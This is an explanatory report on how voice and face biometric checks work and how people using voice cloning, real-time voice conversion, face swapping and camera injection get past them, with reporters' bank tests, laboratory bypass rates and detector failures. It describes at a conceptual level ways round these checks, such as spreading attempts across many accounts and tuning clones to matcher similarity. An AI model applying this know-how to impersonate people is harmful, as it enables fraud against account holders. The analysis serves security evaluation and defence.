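# Defeat of voice biometrics and liveness checks by generative AI

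## How voiceprint and liveness checks work, and where each can be attacked

Voice biometrics and liveness checks are automated ways to verify remotely that a voice or face belongs to the person it seems to belong to. A bank that takes instructions by telephone may compare the caller's speech with a voiceprint, a stored numerical summary of the customer's voice. An online service that opens accounts remotely may ask for a selfie video, compare the face with the portrait on an identity document, and run a liveness check, which tests whether the face comes from a live person present now or from a recording, a mask or a synthetic stream. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the early 2020s an impersonator needed only seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, down from hours. Since 2023, generated voices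 and faces have passed some of the checks in use.

The question is harder for a coalition, meaning a group of people who coordinate at a distance and must know who belongs to the group while an AI that can imitate its members tries to get in. The difficulty depends on the AI, and a useful worst case is the frontier-level impersonator, an assumed adversary with the best current AI, ample recordings of its targets, many parallel attempts and skill at attacking devices. The analysis doesn't require that such an adversary be at work today. Most fraudsters who call banks have less of all these things, so the impersonator would defeat any check that they can defeat, and might also defeat checks that stop them.

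### From a phone call to a score

*What is Voice ID?*, a page for telephone customers of the Irish bank AIB, describes a typical procedure. At enrolment, AIB verifies the caller in its usual way. The caller then repeats the phrase "My Voice is my Password", and the software turns the speech into a voiceprint. On later calls the customer says the phrase again, and the software compares the new sample with the voiceprint and produces a confidence score. An impostor who gets through the bank's questions at enrolment can therefore register their own voice, and the bank will recognise them as the customer on later calls.

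AIB tells its customers that a voiceprint covers more than 100 characteristics, including vocal tract length, pitch, cadence and accent. Engineers used to design such features by hand. Speaker verification systems automatically decide whether speech comes from the person the caller claims to be. Kamel and colleagues explain that current systems use a neural network that learns its own features from a large collection of voices. The network outputs an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for clips of the same speaker and dissimilar lists for clips of different speakers. Ideally, the embedding keeps what is constant about the speaker and drops the words, the room and the handset. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. They added simulated noise,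 echo and telephone compression to part of that speech so that these distortions would affect the embedding less.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and the sum of their products is 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the products cancel and the similarity is 0. The highest possible value is 1. If the caller's score reaches a threshold that the bank has chosen, the software accepts the caller.

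### Setting the threshold

A person's voice produces a slightdifferent embedding each time. A cold, a bad line or a new phone lowers a genuine customer's score, and occasionally a stranger sounds similar. For example, ten genuine calls might score 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59, 0.52 and 0.41, while ten calls from strangers speaking in their own voices might score 0.55, 0.46, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. These numbers are invented, but the overlap is realistic. The choice of threshold determines two error rates. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that the comparison wrongly rejects. The false match rate (some papers say false acceptance rate) is the share of other people wrongly accepted when they make no effort to imitate the target.

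| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine customers. In this example, both error rates are 10% at a threshold of 0.50. This shared value is called the equal error rate, and researchers like it because it reduces a matcher's performance to one number. Some also set the threshold at that point, as in *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning. Working services usually set it higher. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the authentication rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) note that operators tend to favour a low false match rate because a rejected customer can try again or use another method.

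By this measure, speaker verification has improved greatly. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, of 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for a neural network. Borodin and colleagues reached 0.35% on the same benchmark, using clips of only four seconds. At that rate, a system wrongly accepts about one in 285 pairs of recordings from different people and wrongly rejects about one in 285 pairs from the same person. When they degraded the recordings in 26 ways, with filters, noise and compression, the rate rose to 1.99%. They caution that tests with synthetic degradation don't prove how a system performs on real telephone lines.

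### A selfie check

A remote face check uses similar arithmetic but adds a stage. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov et al., 2025) describes a browser session in which the device's camera films the user and sends the footage to anti-spoofing software. Face recognition compares the face with a reference only after that step. Ping Identity, which sells such checks, says in its product documentation that the matching software first finds the face in the image, then compares the live selfie with the portrait on the identity document and returns a confidence score.

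Face matchers and voice matchers work in similar ways. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) applies one training method to both, and notes that the standard training objectives in face verification are equally common in speaker verification. The main difference there is scale, with about two million identities in the training data for faces and 5,994 for voices. So a face matcher also turns a face into an embedding, and someone has to choose a threshold with the same trade-off as for voices.

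Liveness checks are needed because matching alone would accept a good photograph of the right person. The trade publication Biometric Update describes two forms. An active check requires the user to do something, such as move the head or the camera. A passive check requires no action, and the software looks for signs of life or forgery in ordinary footage, such as skin texture, small eye movements, depth or the edge of a mask. NIST (2023) tested passive software on conventional two-dimensional images. Telephone systems can run a comparable detector, which looks for traces of a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser in the sound.

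An active check is hard to pass with a recording because its requests are unpredictable. Footage recorded last week will not contain a turn to the left at the moment the software requests one. Passing the check therefore shows that the footage is responding to instructions live, but not that the face in it belongs to the person responding. The service accepts the applicant if both the match and the liveness result clear their thresholds.

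### Why generated voices and faces score well

A cloned voice is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. One of the two ways to produce it is with text-to-speech software, which takes written words and a sample of the target's voice. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines *zero-shot* systems as those that need only a single sample, and in *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) that sample lasts about three seconds. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 openly available cloning systems and found that likeness to the speaker rose quickly until the sample was roughly 8 to 12 seconds long, then levelled off.

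Developers measure how closely a cloned voice matches the original by running both through a speaker verification model and reporting the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A bank's matcher bases its decision on the same quantity. Developers also use this score in training. In *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD.com, the model generates several versions of a sentence, and training rewards the versions with accurate words and high speaker similarity. The developers first weighted accuracy over similarity by five to one, then reversed the ratio after a few hundred steps.

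Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, use a similar reward, and their clones resembled the reference recordings more than real speech did. They used a standard cloning benchmark whose English part, according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), has 1,088 samples, each pairing a reference recording with a sentence to speak. One verification model gave the clones an average similarity to the reference of 0.762, against 0.734 for genuine human recordings, and a second model gave 0.815 against 0.742. A likely reason is that a clone copies the mood, microphone and room of its one reference recording, while these can change when a person is recorded again. These benchmark averages don't measure the share of clones that a working system would accept. Xiang and colleagues also found that the two models often ranked cloning systems differently, so a clone that scores well with one matcher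 may not score as well with another.

Jin and colleagues found that voice cloning still works less well with noisy samples, long texts and emotional delivery, and that telephone-quality transmission lowered the perceived quality of the cloned speech. But a bank's passphrase is a few words in a neutral tone, which is close to the easiest case for cloning.

The second method, voice conversion, starts from another person's live speech. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as changing the timbre while preserving the words. An operator can therefore hold a conversation and answer surprise questions in the target's voice if the delay is short. *SynthVC* reports a delay of 77.1 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports one well below the 40 to 60 milliseconds usual for comparable methods. Its system needs about 63 milliseconds of computing for each second of speech on a server processor,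 with no graphics card.

Real-time face swapping does for video what voice conversion does for sound. The operator sits in front of a camera, and software replaces the operator's face with the target's while keeping the operator's expression, pose and gaze. According to *ID-Eraser* (2026), nearly all recent systems contain a module that reduces the target's face to an embedding called an identity vector, which determines whose face appears in the output.

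Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, give the clearest account of why developers train face-swapping models on the similarity measure that face matchers use. They swapped five different faces into each of 64 videos. Identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the swaps, while the ordinary reconstruction error, which compares the generated footage with the correct footage in compressed form, varied by less than 0.05. A model trained only on reconstruction error would get almost no signal about whose face it was drawing, so they added a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the face-recognition embeddings of the generated frame and the target. Their system, built for film and live streaming, runs at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for up to ten minutes.

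When an active liveness check requires a head turn, an attacker using a real-time face swap can turn their own head, and the target's rendered face turns with it. Completing the movement therefore doesn't prove that the target is present. The check now depends on whether the requested movement disrupts the rendering, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

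An imitation still has to reach the matcher. In the talk *Injection attack* (2025), Carta, the editor of the European standard on injection attacks, diagrams the system as a chain from data capture through signal processing and matching to the decision and the application, with a store of references alongside. The diagram marks nine points of attack.

The first point of attack is the sensor. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays a fake to the real camera or microphone, such as a printed photograph, a mask, a video on a screen or a cloned voice from a loudspeaker. The second point is just behind the sensor, where the attacker in an injection attack feeds fake media into the software in place of the sensor's signal. At the other seven points, an intruder tampers with the signal processor, the processed sample, the comparison, the score, the decision, the database or the stored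 reference on its way to the comparison. These seven attacks require breaking into the system but not imitating anyone's face or voice. An ordinary fraudster with a face-swapping program cannot carry them out, but the frontier-level impersonator is assumed to have the skill.

When a presentation attack uses a screen, the camera also records the screen's glare, pixel pattern and flatness, and Carta says the best liveness software now detects screens easily. An injection attack delivers the fake with little or no loss of quality and no screen to detect, so the software has to rely on flaws in the generated face or on evidence about the device. Carta sorts injection methods into two classes. The attacker either substitutes a false camera for the real one or replaces genuine images on their way from the camera to the rest of the system. Both methods can deliver a stolen recording, an altered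 one (such as a face swap) or a wholly synthetic person.

The two attacks call for different defences, and testing a system against one gives no evidence of how well it resists the other. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard on presentation attack detection, states that insiders or outsiders can subvert a system at any point, but it covers only attacks at the capture device. A face biometrics product can therefore do well in tests under that standard and have no protection against injected video.

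On an ordinary telephone call, it matters much less whether a caller plays a clone aloud into the handset or feeds it straight into the line, because the bank doesn't control the microphone and receives only telephone audio either way. An app can at least request an attestation from the phone, which is a signed statement about the device's hardware, software or keys.

### What the error rates count

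Testers measure a matcher's false match rate by comparing one person's recording with recordings of other people, none of whom was trying to sound like anyone else. The rate therefore measures security only against what Adler (2007) calls "zero-effort" attackers, though vendors and researchers often quote it as if it covered all impostors. Temoshok and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting biometrics, noting that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks."

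Even among strangers, the error rate depends on which speakers the testers compare. VoxCeleb1 has a hard version in which both speakers in every comparison share a gender and a nationality. Borodin and colleagues found that the equal error rate rose from 0.35% to 1.06% on this version, even though no speaker was impersonating another.

Unlike a stranger's voice, a clone is designed to score in the same range as the genuine speaker. Add ten clones to the earlier example, again with invented scores: 0.77, 0.73, 0.70, 0.69, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.47 and 0.36. At a threshold of 0.50, the matcher accepts eight of them. At 0.60, it accepts no strangers but still accepts six clones. A threshold of 0.78 would reject every clone, but also eight of the ten genuine calls. A matcher could have a false match rate of one in a million and still accept nearly every good imitation, because that rate is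 measured on strangers' voices, not on imitations.

The attack acceptance rate is the share of deliberate imitations that a check accepts. In the example it is 80% at a threshold of 0.50. Papers use several names for this rate, and they cover different parts of the system. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that a liveness detector or similar filter classifies as genuine. IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share that get through the whole system, including the matcher. If a detector lets through 10% of fakes and the matcher accepts 80% of fakes, the whole system accepts 8%, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, since better generators tend to be better at fooling both. An attack acceptance rate also applies only to the attacks tested, so a low rate against printed photographs is little evidence of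 how a check will perform against face swaps.

Studies of detectors often report AUC instead, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three fakes receive suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four genuine samples receive 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Even with this high AUC, a service that blocks everything above 0.65 lets in one of the three fakes. If it lowers the threshold enough to catch that fake, it also blocks one of the four genuine customers.

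Kurmankhojayev and colleagues make the same point about their own detector, which is meant to distinguish a physical camera from software that imitates one. Their models all had an AUC above 0.9 on a collection of 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They considered this not enough to judge practical use, and also examined performance at thresholds that admit 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attacks (measured as APCER).

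All of these rates describe a single attempt. NIST's guideline recommends that a system show an attack acceptance rate (IAPAR) below 7% in testing. That is a decent barrier against one fraudster with one attempt, but ten independent attempts at 7% each would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Services also lock an account after a number of failures, but the lock applies only to that account, so an adversary who can make many attempts in parallel can spread them over every member of a coalition and needs only one to succeed.

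## Reporters' tests of bank and government voice identification

Banks seldom publish how often their telephone systems accept a cloned voice. Most public evidence about systems in everyday use comes from journalists who cloned their own voices, called their own bank or benefits office, and played the clone over the phone.

### A twin at HSBC in 2017

People could fool voice identification well before generative AI. HSBC introduced its Voice ID in 2016. The next year Dan Simmons, a reporter for the BBC technology programme Click, enrolled, and his non-identical twin, Joe, tried to get into the account by imitating him. According to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*, Joe got in on his eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him transfers between accounts, but he couldn't withdraw money.

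The number of attempts HSBC allowed was arguably a bigger weakness than the resemblance between the brothers. Another Click researcher failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system still let him try again. A mimic with a one-in-eight chance of success per attempt would have a 93% chance of getting in within 20 independent attempts. HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints, that it would review the system's sensitivity, and that Voice ID had proved more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases.

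Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication, says its researchers tested voice conversion software against a leading voice matcher in 2014 and got through in 6% to 15% of attempts. By 2023, anyone with a few minutes of recorded speech could try something similar with a commercial cloning service.

### Four tests with cloned voices

In February 2023, Joseph Cox described the first of these tests, on the British bank Lloyds, in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. In March, Nick Evershed tested Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, and later explained the test in Guardian Australia's *How AI fooled Centrelink, and could fool you*. In April, Stern (2023) reported a call to the American bank Chase in a Wall Street Journal column, *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family*. In November 2024, Shari Vahl tested two British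 banks for the BBC in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*.

| Test | Target | Speech used for the clone | Failed tries | Also supplied | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice, February 2023 | Lloyds Bank | About 5 minutes | Several, no count given | Date of birth | Balances, recent transactions and transfers |
| Guardian Australia, March 2023 | Centrelink | 4 minutes | Not disclosed | Customer reference number | The reporter's self-service account |
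| Stern, April 2023 | Chase credit card line | About 90 minutes | None mentioned | Name and address | A human representative |
| Vahl, November 2024 | Santander and Halifax | A radio interview | None mentioned | A call from the registered number | Telephone banking, past the identity check |

Most of the cloning services Cox tried handled his British accent badly, and Lloyds's system rejected the clone several times before he got a version that passed. IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023) also describes several attempts and a few adjustments.

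Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Centrelink, described the system in the Australian test as including liveness detection. The supplier, Nuance, claimed 86% to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. Evershed's success doesn't refute that claim, since repeated attempts can get past a detector that misses only a small share of fakes, and the article did not disclose how many attempts Evershed made. Evershed also needed a customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*, so the voice alone would not have opened the account. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that 3.8 million people used voice identification with Centrelink and more than 7.1 million used it with the tax office.

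Stern's test is the only one of the four with anything like a control. Chase's automated line asked for a name and address and, after the clone gave them, put the call through to a representative. When an intern on Stern's video team imitated her on a call, the system asked for further verification. This suggests that the system could distinguish voices to some extent and that the clone was a better imitation than the intern's, but the comparison rests on one call of each kind. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023) also lists the test, but that entry is an AI-generated summary of the reporting, not independent confirmation.

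Santander and then Halifax accepted a clone of Vahl's voice saying "my voice is my password". Those calls used BBC studio speakers, so Vahl repeated the test at home with an ordinary iPad speaker, and it worked again. This is not very surprising, because a phone line removes much of the sound quality.

Lloyds had told Vice 21 months before the Halifax test that it was aware of synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures. Halifax and Lloyds seem likely to share the same underlying system, since they belong to the same banking group and describe their Voice ID services in almost the same words. If they do, the countermeasures in place by November 2024 did not stop a clone made from a radio interview.

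### How far the tests reach

Each test shows that a clone of one person's voice got past a working system at least once, but none measures an attack acceptance rate. The HSBC case has the fullest count of attempts, with success on the eighth. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any acceptance rate from about 0.3% to 41%. Vahl describes at least three successful calls but doesn't give a total. If there were no other calls, that would suggest a rate above roughly 29% for that voice at those banks.

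The published tests are probably not a fair sample either. Editors have little reason to run a story in which the bank's check worked, so nobody knows how many reporters tried this and gave up. A partial exception is the case of a Business Insider reporter named Hoover, whose experiments with AI hacks had little success. The voice clone failed to change Hoover's debit card PIN and email address, according to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*. A handful of successes and one reported disappointment are too few to show whether most calls of this kind succeed.

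Cox, Evershed and Stern made their clones with cheap or free software, while an expert made Vahl's. A frontier-level impersonator would do at least as well on the voice itself. But the reporters were the real account holders, so they knew their own dates of birth and reference numbers and had their own phones. Some of the recordings were also better than a thief could expect. Cox read text aloud specifically to make the clone, though Stern and Vahl used old broadcasts and videos that a stranger could have found.

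A date of birth adds little protection. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, says in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and addresses are all "readily available" after years of data breaches. The registered phone in the BBC test is a bigger obstacle. Vahl acknowledges that a criminal would need to steal the phone and keep it unlocked, which is possible in a snatch theft but can't be done to thousands of customers at once. Criminals can sometimes make a call display someone else's number, but Vahl did not test whether this would work against either bank.

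The account holder's presence may also have kept the tests from triggering defences that the reporters never saw. A bank can check where a call comes from, which device made it and whether the caller's behaviour fits the customer's history. Biometric Update wrote of the Centrelink test that location data might catch many fraud attempts, but not one made by the account's owner. The reporters therefore tested the voice check while most of the other evidence correctly matched the account holder.

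No reporter described moving money to a stranger's account. They obtained information, or got far enough that a thief could have asked for more. Information alone can be valuable to a thief. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a criminal posing as her bank because he knew her transactions.

### The banks' reply

The banks all gave roughly the same response, that voice is one of several security checks. Chase told Stern that callers must provide additional information to complete transactions. Santander told Vahl that it has "a range of comprehensive checks" which depend on what the customer asks for. Lloyds, Halifax and Santander said that voice identification is more secure than traditional questions about things the customer knows. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, and that voice identification had considerably reduced fraud in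 telephone banking. Santander told Vahl in 2024 that it had seen no fraud resulting from Voice ID.

HSBC UK (2021) reported that Voice ID, then in use by more than 2.8 million active customers, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted theft in a year, and that the rate of attempted fraud had halved. Despite breaking into the account, Vice concluded that most customers were probably better off with voice identification because it protected them from more common frauds such as phishing. It made an exception for public figures, whose recorded speech is easy to find.

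The comparison with security questions is the most convincing part of the reply. A thief can buy a mother's maiden name in a list with a million others, while cloning requires a usable recording of each victim and a phone call to the bank. But HSBC's figures are from May 2021, before cheap cloning. The bank had been using Voice ID for about five years by then, so a fall in attempts in a single year could have had other causes, including thieves moving to other channels. Security questions are also a low standard for comparison. HSBC's *Telephone banking* describes another option, in which the customer logs on to the bank's mobile app during the call and confirms the request there. That requires access to the app, which a cloned voice doesn't provide.

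Voice identification adds a layer of security only if callers must pass it in addition to the other checks, rather than in place of one. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of getting a cloned voice accepted and, independently, a 20% chance of answering the security questions. If the bank requires both, the thief succeeds 6% of the time. If either is enough, the thief succeeds 44% of the time, so the account is less safe than it would be with questions alone.

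Voice identification often replaces another security check. HSBC tells customers that they can repeat the passphrase instead of using the security number. Santander used Voice ID for Mr H, whose learning difficulties prevent him from answering security questions by phone. *DRN-5199685*, a decision on his complaint by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, records that the system had recognised him on 154 of 164 occasions. When it failed in August 2024, an adviser asked him security questions, which he could not answer, and told him he could call back and try Voice ID again or take identification to a branch. The ombudsman thought he would probably have passed on a second call and "avoided the security questions."

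This benefited Mr H, and his case shows why banks are reluctant to give up voice identification. It also shows how hard it would be to fix the problem by raising the threshold, because the system already rejected him about 6% of the time and a stricter one would reject him more often. But a clone that passes avoids the same questions, and an impostor who fails can also call back unless the bank limits attempts.

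According to Santander's *Telephone Banking*, Voice ID works only on calls from the customer's registered phone number. Customers calling from another number must give a security number and either a personal ID or card number. This is a stronger design than accepting a voice from any phone, but much of the protection comes from the phone.

The checks that come after the caller gets in are harder to judge. Halifax's *Voice ID* lists what customers can do through the automated service, including transferring money, paying bills, ordering a replacement card or PIN, and changing their security number. Vahl did not try any of these requests, and Halifax may ask for more proof before some of them. Changing the security number would be especially useful to a thief, because the bank relies on that number when Voice ID fails. An independent test of which requests go through on voice alone would settle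 much of this argument.

The absence of known fraud is limited evidence that voice checks are secure, because when a clone passes, the bank records a successful call from the customer. The bank will learn otherwise only if the customer notices a loss and someone traces it to that call. If the thief only wanted a list of transactions to make a later scam more convincing, investigators may record the scam and never look for the call. But banks in Britain generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, so they have a financial reason to notice if cloned voices start costing them large sums. Their statements are decent evidence that this was not happening on a large scale in 2023 and 2024, but not that the checks stop clones.

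American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a poll of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said that they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes. The question covered all deepfakes, including those that deceive employees, so the poll doesn't show how often cloned voices passed voiceprint checks.

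### Altman's statement

The best-known criticism of voice authentication came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, describes an audience of hundreds of regulators and bank executives. When Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked about fraud by impersonation, Altman replied that "apparently" some financial institutions still accept a voiceprint as authentication for moving a lot of money (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). "That is a crazy thing to still be doing," he said. "AI has fully defeated that." He added that AI had defeated most current ways of authenticating people "other than passwords," and mentioned selfie checks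 in which the user waves at the camera.

Altman offered no test results. He warned that "some bad actor" was going to release the technology, but Cox had used a free public service to get past Lloyds' voice identification more than two years earlier.

Altman has a conflict of interest. IAPP's *GPS 2025* reports that he is chair and co-founder of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human. Biometric Update's *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies 'intelligence too cheap to meter'* treats the speech as preparation for a sales pitch, because if voices and faces no longer identify anyone, banks will need an alternative, and Altman has one to sell. He didn't mention World in his answer to Bowman. This conflict is a good reason not to accept his claim on his authority, but it doesn't make the claim false,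 and the reporters' tests independently support part of it.

The tests support Altman's phrase "fully defeated" if it means that a matching voice is no longer good evidence, by itself, that the customer is calling. They do not support the stronger reading, that any clone will get past any bank, because Lloyds's system rejected Cox's clone several times. Pindrop, which has the opposite commercial interest, accepted Altman's warning but blamed reliance on a single factor rather than voice biometrics itself. In practice its position is close to Altman's, since it wants banks to check for synthetic speech before they compare voices, and to combine the voice with evidence about the device and the caller's behaviour.

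### Who still uses voice identification

None of the six institutions that reporters tested appears to have stopped using voice identification. In November 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still told customers that nobody else could use their voice to reach their account details. The service is optional, and Lloyds advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol because some of these machines share the same voice. This advice suggests that its system does not reliably reject synthetic speech. Halifax, which was about to be rebranded as Lloyds, was still offering the service in August 2026.

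In May 2026, HSBC told British customers that fraudsters may steal or guess a security number but "can't replicate your voice." That claim was doubtful in 2017 and is wrong now. HSBC's *Voice ID* extended the same offer to the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man in July. On a page from August 2025, Santander told customers that Voice ID would recognise an impersonator or a recording. Vahl had played Santander's system a recording of an impersonation nine months earlier.

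Chase was offering voice identification to most customers in June 2026 and planned to extend it to more products, according to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*. Customers don't need to enrol, because the bank can create a voiceprint while they talk to a representative. Chase says some requests need verification beyond a voice match. In American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*, an executive says the bank is also working on defences against fake voices on incoming calls. NIST's guideline bars voice comparison for logging in to US federal services, but it doesn't bind private banks.

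Centrelink was still enrolling callers in March 2026. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* explains that a caller without a PIN repeats "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times and then waits for an officer to confirm the enrolment.

The belief that voices can't be copied also persists outside the banks. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5929733*, from early 2026, concerns a customer who failed the voice check at first direct, an HSBC brand. The ombudsman found the bank's reliance on Voice ID reasonable, partly because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN." That statement is mistaken, but the complaint was about accents and consent, so nobody had given the ombudsman the evidence on cloning.

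Some suppliers have left the market. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its call-centre voice identification in May 2025, set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, and referred customers to Pindrop, another voice authentication company, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributes such departures largely to a small market, high costs and privacy law, so they are weak evidence that cloning drove the companies out. However, Microsoft, which bought Nuance in 2022, later announced a new voice biometrics feature for call centres in *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026). The feature, announced in August 2026 and set for general release on 15 September, can verify callers whether they are speaking to an AI agent or a person.

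## Laboratory tests of cloned speech against voiceprint matching and detectors

Unlike the reporters, laboratory researchers can submit thousands of clones and count how many pass. They usually work without a bank's own software, a live telephone line or fraud controls, so their pass rates apply to the components they tested, not to any bank's full system.

### How many clones a strict matcher accepts

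Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three openly available cloning systems on 20 minutes of genuine speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, in a public speech collection. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 turn text into speech, and RVC converts another speaker's voice into the target's. Each system then produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per speaker, for a total of 50 hours across the three systems.

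The matcher was an ECAPA-TDNN network, a common design for producing speaker embeddings. Hong and colleagues set its threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, which means it accepts one stranger in 10,000. They then measured the matcher's attack acceptance rate, which they call the bypass rate.

| Cloning system | Attack acceptance rate | Average similarity to the target | Attack acceptance rate divided by false match rate |
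|---|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 | 4,310 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 | 5,620 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 | 8,270 |

The matcher was therefore thousands of times as likely to accept a clone as a stranger's voice. These ratios are rough, because a rate as low as 0.01% is hard to measure and one pair of similar speakers can change it. But even if the actual false match rate were ten times higher, the ratios would still be in the hundreds.

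A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Hong and colleagues say that two genuine recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. They don't report the threshold, but it was probably near 0.58, since clones averaging 0.558 passed slightly less than half the time and clones averaging 0.598 passed slightly more than half the time. The average Bert-VITS2 clone, at 0.679, was well inside the genuine range.

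The abstract says that voice cloning can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems," but the paper reports no test of a commercial product. The researchers trained their own matcher on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech. A commercial matcher trained on telephone calls in the customers' language might do better.

The clones probably also benefited from being made with twenty minutes of clean speech, more than a thief will have for most people, and from not passing through a telephone line. The paper doesn't test how the rates fall with less speech, although it lists GPT-SoVITS as needing only 30 seconds to two minutes. However, the researchers counted every clip, whereas an attacker can generate many and submit the best, much as Cox did with Lloyds. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how an undefended matcher responds to competent clones, but not to the rate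 at any particular bank.

### Why a good detector failed on unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues also trained a synthetic-speech detector that combines two existing parts. XLS-R, a network pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, turns the sound into features, and AASIST, a classifier, checks those features for traces of synthesis. They used 30 of the 50 speakers for training, ten for tuning and the last ten for testing. The detector's equal error rate was 0.83%, compared with 1.37% to 12.43% for four older designs.

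The speakers in that test were new to the detector, but the three cloning systems were not. The next test used 157 genuine clips and 169 synthetic ones from eight unseen generators. The equal error rate rose to 24.84%, with the detector rejecting 39 of the genuine clips and accepting 42 of the fakes.

With so few clips, that rate could be off by about seven percentage points either way. Most of the fakes came from systems that are closed or available only as demonstrations, so the clips may differ in recording format as well as in generator. Some of the eight systems also don't clone voices: one produces spatial sound for two ears, and two create a voice from a written description. These are reasons to distrust the exact figure, but other researchers have found the same weakness with much larger collections.

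Detectors have this weakness because they are trained on genuine and synthetic recordings and learn whatever features separate the two. The easiest features to learn often come from the vocoder, the last stage of many speech generators, which turns a compressed description of sound into a waveform. A vocoder can leave small breaks in the phase of the sound waves or distort the resonances of the vocal tract. Once a detector recognises these marks, it classifies almost every training clip correctly, so it has few errors left from which to learn anything more general about human speech.

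Hong and colleagues inspected the detector's failures and found them concentrated in speech from high-quality diffusion models, which generate sound by gradually removing noise. This speech had natural rhythm, consistent phase and realistic breathing, so it lacked the marks the detector had learned.

*SpeechFake* (2025) describes a cleaner version of the experiment, in which a separate detector was trained on each of eight recent generators. The detectors had low error rates on their own generator and usually much higher rates on the others. One exception was the detector trained on FireRedTTS, which also worked on ChatTTS, presumably because the two generators leave similar traces.

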